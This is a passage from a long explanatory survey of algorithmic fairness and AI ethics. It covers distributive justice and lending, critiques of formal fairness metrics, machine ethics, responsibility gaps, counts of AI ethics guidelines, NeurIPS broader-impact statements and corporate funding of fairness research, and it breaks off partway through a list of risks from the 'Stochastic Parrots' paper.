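Their next paper, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, proposed a division of labour. Fairness would be a property of the prediction, and would require that errors not depend systematically on who the person is. Justice would be a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. With ten loans and 100 applicants, a bank could follow any of these principles:

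| Principle | Who gets the ten loans |
|---|---|
| Equality of treatment | The winners of a lottery |
| Desert | Those most likely to repay, if reliability is what earns a loan |
| Need | Those furthest from a decent standard of living |
| Efficiency | Those whose lives a loan would improve most |

A decision can then be just and unfair at once. A bank that rewards reliability has a just rule if reliability is a good reason to lend, but its predictions are unfair if its model underestimates how often women repay. Kuppler and colleagues say that justice and fairness never conflict, so an institution can have both.

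Separating the two steps helps to locate a disagreement, but the separation is not clean, because someone must decide what to predict before anyone can measure an error. A bank that predicts repayment has already leaned towards lending by desert. To lend by need, it would have to train a different model. Kuppler and colleagues also decline to say which principle an institution should choose. They expect banks, politicians, applicants and the press to bargain over it, but applicants usually have the least bargaining power.

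*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) is more optimistic about the metrics and connects them to a wider range of theories. A metric can measure how much a decision helps or harms people, as the table of lending rules does, and its goal can be something other than equality between groups. Philosophy can also guide individual fairness. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) notes that whoever chooses the similarity measure must decide which features count, and could exclude features that result from bad luck.

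### Starting from the people affected

The activist route into the field started with particular harms. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to combine research on biased AI with art and campaigning. The organisation came to question the use of facial recognition as well as its accuracy, which partly answers the objection that Benthall heard. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon paused police use of its product for a year. The protests probably influenced these decisions more than any error rate did.

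Social scientists in Europe developed the idea of data justice. Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable interviewed British activists after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. They reported in 2016 that campaigners for social causes tended to leave surveillance to specialists in technology and law, and proposed "data justice" as a way to connect surveillance with those causes. In 2017 Linnet Taylor defined it as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the data they produce. Visibility can help or hurt, so the immigrant with 15 years of foreign repayments wants the credit bureau to know more about her, while a neighbour may want it to know less.

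Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020) asks who gets to design a technology. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender, describes airport body scanners whose operators must select "male" or "female" before each scan. The machine then flags any part of the body that differs from its template for that sex, which leads to a search. More accurate detection of "male" and "female" bodies would not help. Costanza-Chock wants the communities that a technology affects to lead its design. A bank that took this approach would have to do much more than consult those communities at the end. Immigrants who want easier credit, however, might design a quite different bank from immigrants who fear debt.

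*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, compares parts of the AI industry to colonial rule. Its examples include poorly paid workers who label data for companies in richer countries, and firms that test tools where legal protection is weak. An audit of the finished model would not reveal either practice. In a *Nature* essay the same year, Pratyusha Kalluri told researchers to stop asking whether AI is good or fair and to ask how it shifts power. A perfectly calibrated credit score could still shift power to banks if it told them more about their customers without giving customers more say over the terms of credit.

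Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang went further in 2021 by proposing "algorithmic reparation". They argued that algorithms should actively favour people whom past injustice has disadvantaged, since a neutral system will preserve the disadvantage. A lender might give better terms to families from districts that banks once redlined. The proposal's aim is clear, but it faces the same legal difficulty as Hardt and colleagues' method, because it may require lenders to treat people differently by race.

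The conference gradually accepted such work, though it never added justice to its name. The organisers of the 2014 workshop had asked for formal definitions and tests. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 opens with a statement of scope that invites work on "structural and individual (in)equity" and "justice in systems and policy". That year's programme included papers on fairness metrics as well as "Algorithmic Reproductive Justice" and "Data Feminism for AI".

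### Five traps

The most systematic criticism of formal fairness came partly from people who had helped to build it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, and not of software by itself. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. The paper argues that this habit leads fairness researchers into five traps.

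| Trap | What researchers leave out | How it might look at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people and institutions around the model | Loan officers overrule the model more often for immigrants |
| Portability | Differences between settings | The bank reuses a fairness tool designed for hiring |
| Formalism | Aspects of fairness that formulas cannot express | Error rates are equal, but nobody can contest a refusal |
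| Ripple effect | Changes that the technology itself causes | Applicants learn to game the score, and officers stop using their judgement |
| Solutionism | The possibility that technology is not the best answer | The bank builds a better score when a public loan guarantee would help more |

Because of the framing trap, a mathematical guarantee of fairness in a model's recommendations may not hold for the final decisions. Suppose a model recommends approval for 60% of each group, and loan officers overturn 5% of those recommendations for native-born applicants and 20% for immigrants. The approval rates become 57% and 48%. Selbst and colleagues describe the same problem in bail hearings, where judges often ignore a risk score or depart from it in biased ways.

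The paper's account of the formalism trap starts with the conflict between fairness criteria, which mathematics cannot settle. It also questions whether any formula could fully define fairness. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. The law on disparate impact also involves a procedure. A selection ratio below 0.8 is only a first step, after which the employer can try to show that a test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can try to show that a less discriminatory one would work as well. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to turn the 0.8 rule into a formula in 2015.

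Credit scores are an example of a ripple effect. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who contrasts credit scoring with an engineer's study of a bridge, which does not change the bridge. A lender that labels someone a risk charges her more, which makes her more likely to default, so the model's prediction looks correct in the next year's data.

UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* advises designers to avoid solutionism by considering that the best solution may not involve technology and by asking which values a system will neglect because it cannot quantify them.

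A defender of formal work can reply that all models leave things out, and that a bad abstraction should be replaced with a better one. Researchers can record what loan officers do and add it to the model, as the calculation above does in two lines. Selbst and colleagues accept much of this. They call most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms, and want researchers to draw the boundary of the system widely enough to include the people in it. This makes models less portable, since a model of one bank's loan officers is of little use to another bank, and portability matters in a discipline that rewards general methods. The reply has less force against the formalism trap, because widening the model does not give a refused applicant a hearing.

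### Discrimination without a culprit

In *Where fairness fails*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) argues that fairness research inherited three weaknesses from antidiscrimination law. Researchers look for individual "bad actors", such as one biased dataset or careless programmer. They consider one kind of disadvantage at a time and pay little attention to those who benefit. They also concentrate on a short list of goods, such as jobs and loans, at the expense of dignity and respect.

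A lawsuit against General Motors in the 1970s shows the problem with considering race and sex separately. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off its newest workers, Black women lost their jobs. The court would not let them combine race and sex claims, and it saw no sex discrimination because the company had long employed white women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later used this case to develop the idea of intersectionality.

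Fairness researchers can partly answer this by measuring the combinations, as *Gender Shades* did. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, so the bank's 2,000 applicants would average fewer than two per group. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, takes a deeper objection from Alex Hanna and colleagues, which is that group metrics treat races as interchangeable categories, although race is a hierarchy with a history. The categories are also uncertain, since people may describe their own race differently from how an interviewer would.

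The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of injustice without a culprit. In her example, a single mother called Sandy must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She finds nothing affordable near her job, spends her savings on a car so she can live further out, and then cannot pay the deposit on a new flat. The landlords, the developer and the estate agents have all followed the rules and even been polite to her. She may still become homeless, as may many others in her position.

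Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, develops a similar case about a woman called Mandy who needs a bank loan, and argues that fairness metrics cannot detect this kind of wrong. These metrics compare how a lender distributes loans, but leave out the housing market, wages and credit rules that put some people in a weak position before they apply. Kasirzadeh also adopts Young's forward-looking view of responsibility, in which everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a duty to help change it, even if nobody is to blame. At the invented bank, that would include the data scientists, the credit bureau, and the employers who discount foreign qualifications.

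A duty shared this widely may get lost, as in Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. Young replied that those who have more power over a process, or benefit more from it, have a larger duty. Still, it is hard to see what a forum in Bovens's sense could ask of an actor who has done nothing wrong. Structural injustice explains the loan case better than any error rate does, but it gives a court less to base a ruling on. Naudts (2024), who also builds on Young, looks instead to democratic institutions through which people could make their needs heard and recognised in how digital systems are run.

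*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends the metrics by giving them a clear moral purpose. It proposes first choosing a just pattern, such as equal outcomes for everyone, and then measuring whether actual decisions depart from that pattern more for some groups than for others. The paper calls such systematic departures structural injustices, but it limits the term to what a decision system's data can reveal. Sandy's case would mostly fall outside this definition, because the lender's data would show a missing deposit but none of the events that led to it.

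### What formal work can do for justice

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe and five colleagues, is the best-known defence of technical work against these critics. Abebe and her colleagues accept that computing cannot solve social problems by itself, but describe four ways it can help. Researchers can diagnose a problem by measuring it. They can force an institution to state its goals precisely enough for others to dispute them. They can prove that a promised technical solution is impossible. An algorithm can also draw attention to an injustice that people had stopped noticing, as COMPAS did for bail.

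The strongest evidence for diagnosis comes from American health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. It used predicted medical costs to stand in for illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Correcting the gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), also about health care, describes AI bias as a structural injustice that arises when AI systems combine with other social factors to worsen inequality. Obermeyer's team measured such a combination with ordinary statistics. The correction would not have addressed why the health system spent less on Black patients.

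In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2021) tries to connect the measurements to wider reform. He objects that researchers in formal fairness study one decision and treat everything around it as fixed. The conflict between criteria matters so much because groups start from unequal positions and because a bad score has severe consequences. Reformers can work on both the inequality and the consequences. If refused applicants could borrow from a public fund at a modest rate, the 150 immigrants the bank wrongly refused would lose much less, whichever criterion the bank used.

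This also helps answer the engineers' complaint that "justice" is too vague to build into a system. Some demands of justice can become technical requirements. Need can become a ranking rule, publicity a duty to test and explain, and the difference principle a comparison of designs. Other demands are precise enough but must be carried out by someone other than the engineers. "Do not use this score to evict people" is a clear instruction to a landlord, and no change to the model will carry it out. Wilfried Hinsch, a philosopher who writes about selection by algorithm, proposes two requirements, only the first of which a lender can check from its own decisions. The burden on each individual must be proportionate, and the procedure must fit into a just overall distribution.

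The complaint is more serious where people disagree about justice itself. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) starts from the old formula that justice gives each person what they are due, then asks whether ability, need, legal rights, contribution or equal worth should decide what that is. It argues that choosing the criteria for an AI system is therefore a judgement about justice. An engineer can implement any of these five criteria but has no special authority to choose among them.

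English exam grades became a public test of this in August 2020. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a model to award A-levels, the qualifications universities use for admissions. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the model turned each ranking into grades based largely on the results of earlier pupils at the same school. It lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. An outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' results. After protests, the government restored the teachers' grades within days. This raised the share of top grades from about a quarter to 38%, and universities had to find room for the extra students.

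In *Precision justice*, Boenig-Liptsin (2025) treats the Ofqual episode as an example of a wider hope that, with enough data, a model can place everyone where they ought to be. Boenig-Liptsin traces this hope to the United States of the 1970s and finds that it combined ideas about just distribution with techniques for identifying people and assessing their risks. The criticism applies to some of the philosophers as well as to the engineers, because a better theory of distribution would have given Ofqual a better target but would not have answered the many pupils who objected to having a formula decide their future at all.

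## How do these agendas relate to the wider literature on ethics?

Philosophers and computer scientists had written about the ethics of computing for decades before anyone compared a model's error rates across groups of people. They asked who is to blame when a machine does harm, whether a machine could reason about right and wrong, and whether it could have rights. Researchers on fairness, accountability and justice drew on some of this work and ignored much of the rest. Since about 2016, companies and governments have also published hundreds of statements of ethical principles, most of which mention fairness.

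### Computer ethics

During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on the automatic control of guns. In a 1948 book he wrote that computing had an "unheard-of importance for good and for evil". In *AI Ethics*, Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021) follow the philosopher Terry Bynum in treating that book and another from 1950 as the start of computer ethics.

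James Moor, also a philosopher, explained in 1985 why computers needed an ethics of their own. People can program a computer to do almost any task, so computers keep gaining abilities that no existing rule covers, a gap Moor called a policy vacuum. He added that people often have to clarify a concept before they can write the rule. Courts, for instance, could not say who owned a program before deciding whether it was more like an idea or a text. The loan example is unclear in a similar way. If a bank deletes its applicants' birthplaces but its model infers them from other data, it is unclear whether the bank has used birthplace.

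Helen Nissenbaum's two 1996 papers, on bias and on accountability, belonged to computer ethics, and researchers on algorithms still use their vocabulary. These researchers took less from the ethics of software engineering. Peter Asaro, a media scholar, recalls in an essay for Public Seminar (2024) that it dealt mostly with "safety critical" software, such as control systems for aircraft and nuclear plants, and to some extent with data security. The typical harm in those areas is an accident or a break-in, whereas the admissions program at St George's caused harm while working as designed.

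### Machines that reason about right and wrong

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements. In 2006 Moor distinguished four ways in which a machine can be an ethical agent:

- An ethical-impact agent simply has moral consequences. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced boys in Qatar's camel races.
- An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built in, like a cash machine designed to pay out the correct sum.
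- An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from moral principles.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and has the consciousness and free will that we attribute to adult humans.

The bank's model is an ethical-impact agent. If the bank constrains it to satisfy equalised odds, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. Most technical work on fairness goes no further, but machine ethicists wanted to build explicit ethical agents.

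The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* sorts attempts at machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. MoralDM, a top-down program, starts from general rules. It normally picks the option with the best results, but selects inaction if that option would violate a value people treat as sacred. Marcello Guarini took a bottom-up approach. He trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, then tested it on new cases. His method has the same weakness as the program at St George's, since the network can only learn the opinions of whoever labelled the cases. Hybrid systems combine general principles with learning from cases.

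Self-driving cars made the subject popular in the 2010s. Journalists and researchers revived the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, millions of people chose online whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Asaro considers most of this discussion a distraction based on a misunderstanding of the thought experiment's purpose, but he grants that it made people aware that someone would have to decide how such systems behave.

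A bibliometric study also called *AI Ethics* (2024) finds that the literature moved from giving machines human-like qualities to designing systems around human needs. Fairness research was part of that move, as researchers turned from what a machine should decide to what institutions were already doing with machines. They had real cases to study, such as the courts' use of COMPAS in 2016, while nobody had a machine that could be trusted with a moral dilemma. The older tradition has lasted better in some places than in others. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* reports that 110 of the Chinese academic papers it reviewed referred to ethical guidelines, and 37 cited the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Language models have also revived the practical question of what a machine should decide, because chatbots have to respond when people ask them for moral advice.

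### When nobody could have known

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We usually blame people for a machine's actions only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen what it would do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. The gap differs from Nissenbaum's problem of many hands because investigators could know what everybody did and still find no one to blame.

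Suppose the bank's model updates itself every night, and after a year it begins to refuse people who apply late in the evening. Nobody chose or foresaw that rule, but one could still hold responsible whoever chose to use a model that rewrites itself and let it run for a year without checking it. Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky, in their part of the work by Borenstein and colleagues, make a similar argument about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Malicious users taught it to write anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Its developers could not have predicted the particular messages, but they could have tested it in a closed setting first. Wolf and Grodzinsky conclude that learning software puts extra responsibility on those who write, train and release it.

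This reply shrinks the gap a good deal, but it doesn't cover a developer who took every reasonable precaution. The law can still make that developer pay without finding anyone at fault, as it does with some defective products. But compensation may not satisfy a victim who wants somebody to deserve blame. John Danaher has called this remaining problem a retribution gap.

Research on algorithmic accountability mostly avoids the dispute over blame. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a bank that refuses applicants must explain the refusals to a regulator whether or not anyone at the bank is guilty, and the regulator can order it to stop. This is probably more useful to a refused applicant than a verdict on who was to blame.

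### Privacy and rights for machines

The philosophy of privacy is older than computing and produced its own technical field. In Nissenbaum's influential theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who tells her doctor that she is depressed has no complaint if the doctor tells a specialist, but she does if her bank finds out. This idea is difficult for fairness researchers to accommodate because they need sensitive data to detect discrimination, and applicants may have good reasons not to tell a bank their race.

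Fairness research never took up the moral status of machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three approaches to it. On one, a machine has moral status if it has a capacity such as autonomy. On another, we have only indirect duties concerning machines, perhaps because people who abuse a lifelike robot may become crueller to each other. The third focuses on how people actually relate to a machine. Keith Miller, another contributor to the work by Borenstein and colleagues, regards personhood as something a society decides to grant, and denies that a scientific test could settle the matter.

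In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) found no discussion of machine consciousness in any of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and thought the omission could be justified because the technology was purely speculative. He was more critical of how little the guidelines covered political abuse of AI and the hidden harms of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling.

Some people affiliated with FAccT complain that the conference is poorly connected to moral and political philosophy. Fewer than one in ten of the papers accepted in 2026 were mainly about the field's moral foundations, which gives the complaint some support. But philosophers prefer to publish in journals, so a count of conference papers understates their part in the debate. Kuppler and colleagues found weak links between fairness metrics and theories of distributive justice, which is stronger evidence for the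 complaint.

### Counting principles

Companies, governments and campaigners have published principles for AI that often use the same words. Several teams have counted these words to see whether people around the world agree about the ethics of AI.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents from lists of links, web searches and the references in documents they had already found. One researcher tagged relevant passages, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles, and two researchers then sorted the tags into 11 groups. Hagendorff chose guidelines that had proved important internationally and left out most company policies. He counted a topic only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document was very short. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), sorted the principles in 36 documents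 into eight themes. They counted a document towards a theme if it contained any principle listed under that theme.

| Review | Documents | Justice or fairness | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 81% | 71% | 56% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and one person then checked all the work. The team started with a list of principles from earlier reviews, merged those that overlapped, and ended with 17, including one for justice and fairness and one for accountability and liability. Fairness was among the most cited principles in 2014, accountability was the leading concern in 2017, and transparency overtook it in 2018.

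The percentages in the table are hard to compare because the reviewers defined their categories differently. Jobin and colleagues placed the right to challenge a decision, such as a refused application, under justice, while Fjeld and colleagues placed it under accountability. A document that called only for a right to appeal would therefore count toward a different principle in each review. Jobin and colleagues' accountability figure also covers responsibility, liability and "acting with integrity", so a company's document could count toward it without committing the company to answer to anyone.

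Counting documents also gives each the same weight. Hagendorff's collection includes a 75-word list of principles from Microsoft and a document of about 108,000 words from the engineers' association IEEE, and each adds one to the total for fairness. The documents also come from a small part of the world. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of Jobin's documents, and no African or South American country issued any. Corrêa and colleagues collected more than twice as many documents, but only one came from Africa.

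### One word, several meanings

Even a perfect count of the ethics guidelines that mention "fairness" would show only that many people use the word. A bank and the immigrants it refused loans could both endorse fair lending and still disagree about which measure should be equal across groups. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* notes that the reviewers of guidelines looked mainly for convergence.

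Jobin and colleagues also found many differences among the documents. Some treated justice as the removal of bias, others as respect for diversity, a right of appeal or a fair share of AI's benefits. Companies wrote about discrimination much less than about bias and fairness, perhaps because people can sue over discrimination. The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability. They variously held developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible, and they differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Approaches to privacy also differed. Fjeld and colleagues contrasted an Indian discussion paper, which called for citizens to understand enough to give real consent, with a Chinese white paper that described using AI to learn more about people than they had agreed to reveal.

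Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known argument against relying on such documents in "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (2019). Many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Mittelstadt argued that these work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, since doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first
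- a long professional history that has shaped what a good doctor does
- tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees
- legal and professional penalties, including the loss of a licence.

A data scientist at a bank works for the bank and owes its applicants no comparable duty. No professional body can bar her from practising for building an unfair model. If her employer's principles include "fairness", she still has to guess which kind to apply.

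There is some experimental evidence that software developers take little notice of codes of ethics. In an earlier version of his paper, Hagendorff (2019) reports a study by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 ethical decisions to make. Participants who had seen the ACM's code of ethics did not differ significantly on any decision from those who had not. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, so the result may not hold for codes that managers enforce or colleagues discuss. But few published AI principles come with enforcement. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents they reviewed as soft law, meaning guidelines without legal force.

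Hagendorff and Asaro both suspect that companies like principles because a voluntary promise can help persuade legislators that no law is needed. Google published its principles in 2018 while employees were protesting against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons, but Google's chief executive would not say whether Maven counted as part of a weapon.

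Mittelstadt's critics can point out that his title, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, leaves room for principles to help alongside other measures. Medicine acquired its committees and penalties gradually, and a vague principle can be a first step towards a precise rule. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* describes how several governments adopted national AI principles around 2020 and then detailed guidance on implementation followed. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, refers in its preamble to the principles that an EU expert group published in 2019. Elizabeth Seger (2022) defends principles on different grounds. She concedes that it is hard to derive rules from high-level principles, but thinks they can slowly change a profession's culture by making some questions normal to ask.

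Both replies have merit, but neither shows that the counts measure agreement. Legislators had to decide which systems the Act would cover, what the makers of those systems must do and how large the fines would be. The earlier agreement on the word "fairness" had not settled any of these details, and companies and governments fought over them for three years after the European Commission proposed the Act.

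### NeurIPS asks its authors

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to make ethical reflection a routine part of AI research by requiring every author to add a statement on the "broader impact" of their work, covering its possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that NeurIPS gave limited guidance, though it did tell theorists what to write if they foresaw no effect on society. Other researchers published two unofficial guides.

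The penalties were mild. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), NeurIPS told reviewers to check the broader impact statements but did not reject papers solely because of them. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, and the technically strong ones went to a group of ethics advisers. Only 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven conditionally, requiring a revised statement or the removal of problematic data.

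In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences*, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of 300 statements by hand. The topics included privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, and some statements included ways to reduce harm. The statements varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Specificity matters because "this method could be misused" is true of almost any method, while "a landlord could use this method to infer a tenant's health from electricity bills" describes a problem somebody could work on.

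*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) extended the analysis to all 1,898 statements, comparing how far authors engaged with the task, and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits, across subjects, countries and types of employer. It concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer expectations and more open discussion. Authors had little incentive to be candid, because describing a serious harm gave reviewers a reason to worry about the paper, while writing three bland sentences carried very little risk. Many authors could not have done much better even with the best of intentions, since a specialist in optimisation has no training in predicting how landlords, for example, will behave.

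In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Along with questions about proofs, code and data, it included one on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, which they could answer with no or "not applicable". The conference kept its ethics review and expanded it. A checklist is quicker to fill in and easier to check, but authors only have to say whether they have considered the consequences of their work, whereas in 2020 they had to name some, even though the statements were bland.

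## Who has funded and employed the researchers, and has it shaped what they study?

Technology companies have paid for much of the research into whether their own products are fair. They have employed researchers, sponsored conferences and given grants to universities. Foundations and governments have also funded the field. This money helped the field grow, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what researchers studied or concluded, because critics have documented many financial ties but few of their effects.

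### Salaries, sponsorship and grants

Microsoft was paying for fairness research before the field had a name. Cynthia Dwork worked there when she co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame reports that Dwork told him discriminatory advertising had long worried her. Her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was developing a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems".

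Microsoft set up a research group called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Its members also help run academic conferences. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, for example, was a programme co-chair of NeurIPS in 2021 and has sat on FAccT's steering committee. Google had a similar team, Ethical AI, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Companies probably spend more on salaries than on anything else in the field, but sponsorship is much easier to measure.

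*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that sponsors gave FAccT $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of what the conference cost. Companies provided 71% of this and foundations the rest. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. Registration fees brought in $187,000, slightly less than FAccT spent on travel and accessibility grants. Other computer science conferences rely on companies even more. Klaudia Jaźwińska reviewed 25 leading ones and found no non-profit or government science agency among the ten biggest sponsors.

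In the best-known public programme, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon planned to spend about $10 million each on fairness research over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In the last round, in 2022, NSF announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects, on subjects from speech recognition to risk scores in juvenile justice.

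Amazon had no say in which proposals won. But the NSF call for proposals required every project to have a lead researcher with expertise in computer science and to show "computational innovation". A philosopher with a theory of fair lending could join a team but not lead one. These terms suited both Amazon and the NSF's computing directorate, so they are weak evidence of company influence.

### The case for capture

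Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab and came to see the whole subject as part of a lobbying strategy. A government can leave a technology alone, require technical adjustments to it, or restrict or ban its use. Companies can accept the first two policies, and research on "unbiased" systems makes technical adjustments look sufficient. While several American cities were banning facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

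Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies founded in 2016 and universities and charities later joined. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a Californian bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. The draft set minimum standards for using the scores, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of them. After they objected, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say".

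The emails are good evidence that the Partnership softened criticism. The companies' motive is less clear because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major ones sold risk scores for bail. The Intercept article also describes AI ethics as "a field conjured by a corporate lobby", but fairness research was already a small field before companies joined it and made it much larger. Pedreschi and colleagues were looking for discrimination in data in 2008, and the 2014 workshop in Montreal was partly a response to the White House.

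In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used professors' websites and CVs to count financial ties between 14 companies and computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded outside scientists through a research council while its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

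| Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Funding unknown | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 118 | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 52 | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 16 | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last column adds past jobs, internships and support during graduate study. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely than AI professors in general to have received direct funding, so the figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethics. A third of the ethics group (16 people) published too little to classify, so the true share with direct funding could be between 39% and 71%. Press reports tended to leave out these details. VentureBeat, for instance, wrote that nearly 60% of researchers at the four universities had taken money from major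 technology companies.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that regular contact with a funder can change a researcher's views without anybody intending it. This is plausible, but they did not compare the work of funded and unfunded professors, so they cannot show from their figures that it happened. They do not accuse the companies of trying to manipulate anyone, and they point out that the tobacco industry's intentions came to light only through lawsuits.

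Medical researchers have compared company-sponsored studies with other studies many times. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews which found that company-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor more often than other trials do, even when the methods are sound. Its only example from fairness research is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software from the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics paid the university team, set the scope of the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive. The software met the 0.8 standard for selection rates, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited".

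The paper disclosed the arrangement, and the researchers could read source code that outsiders would not normally see. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, though they cannot know. Their stronger criticism is that the auditors tested the software against the company's definition of fairness without asking whether that definition was the right one, or whether such software helps job applicants at all. This is only one paper, so it does not show how common the problem is.

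### What company researchers produced

Company employees also wrote some of the field's sharpest criticism, which a simple theory of corporate capture would not predict. Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published the error rates of Microsoft's own face-analysis product. Mitchell's team at Google developed model cards, and Google staff wrote most of the procedure for internal audits. Iason Gabriel was at DeepMind when he argued that AI systems should do as much as possible for the worst-off.

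Companies also hold the data and systems. The NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* argues that companies can apply results faster when researchers work on real data and systems. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access, though they would prefer laws that require them to. *Gender Shades* was an exception because it did not need special access to the companies' systems.

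Activists have also benefited from company money. At the 2020 conference in Barcelona, Google's ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair of self-published magazines. The exhibitors included a group campaigning against police surveillance in Los Angeles. Young and colleagues call the fair the most successful example of FAccT featuring activists, but add that it gave Google a radical image. Ten months later, Google was in a public dispute with one of the team's leaders.

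### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models. Google's search engine already used one. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft that set out four risks:

- Training the models uses a great deal of energy and money. The benefits go mostly to rich organisations, while climate change hurts poor communities most.
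- The training texts are too numerous for anyone to check, so they may teach a model racist or sexist language.
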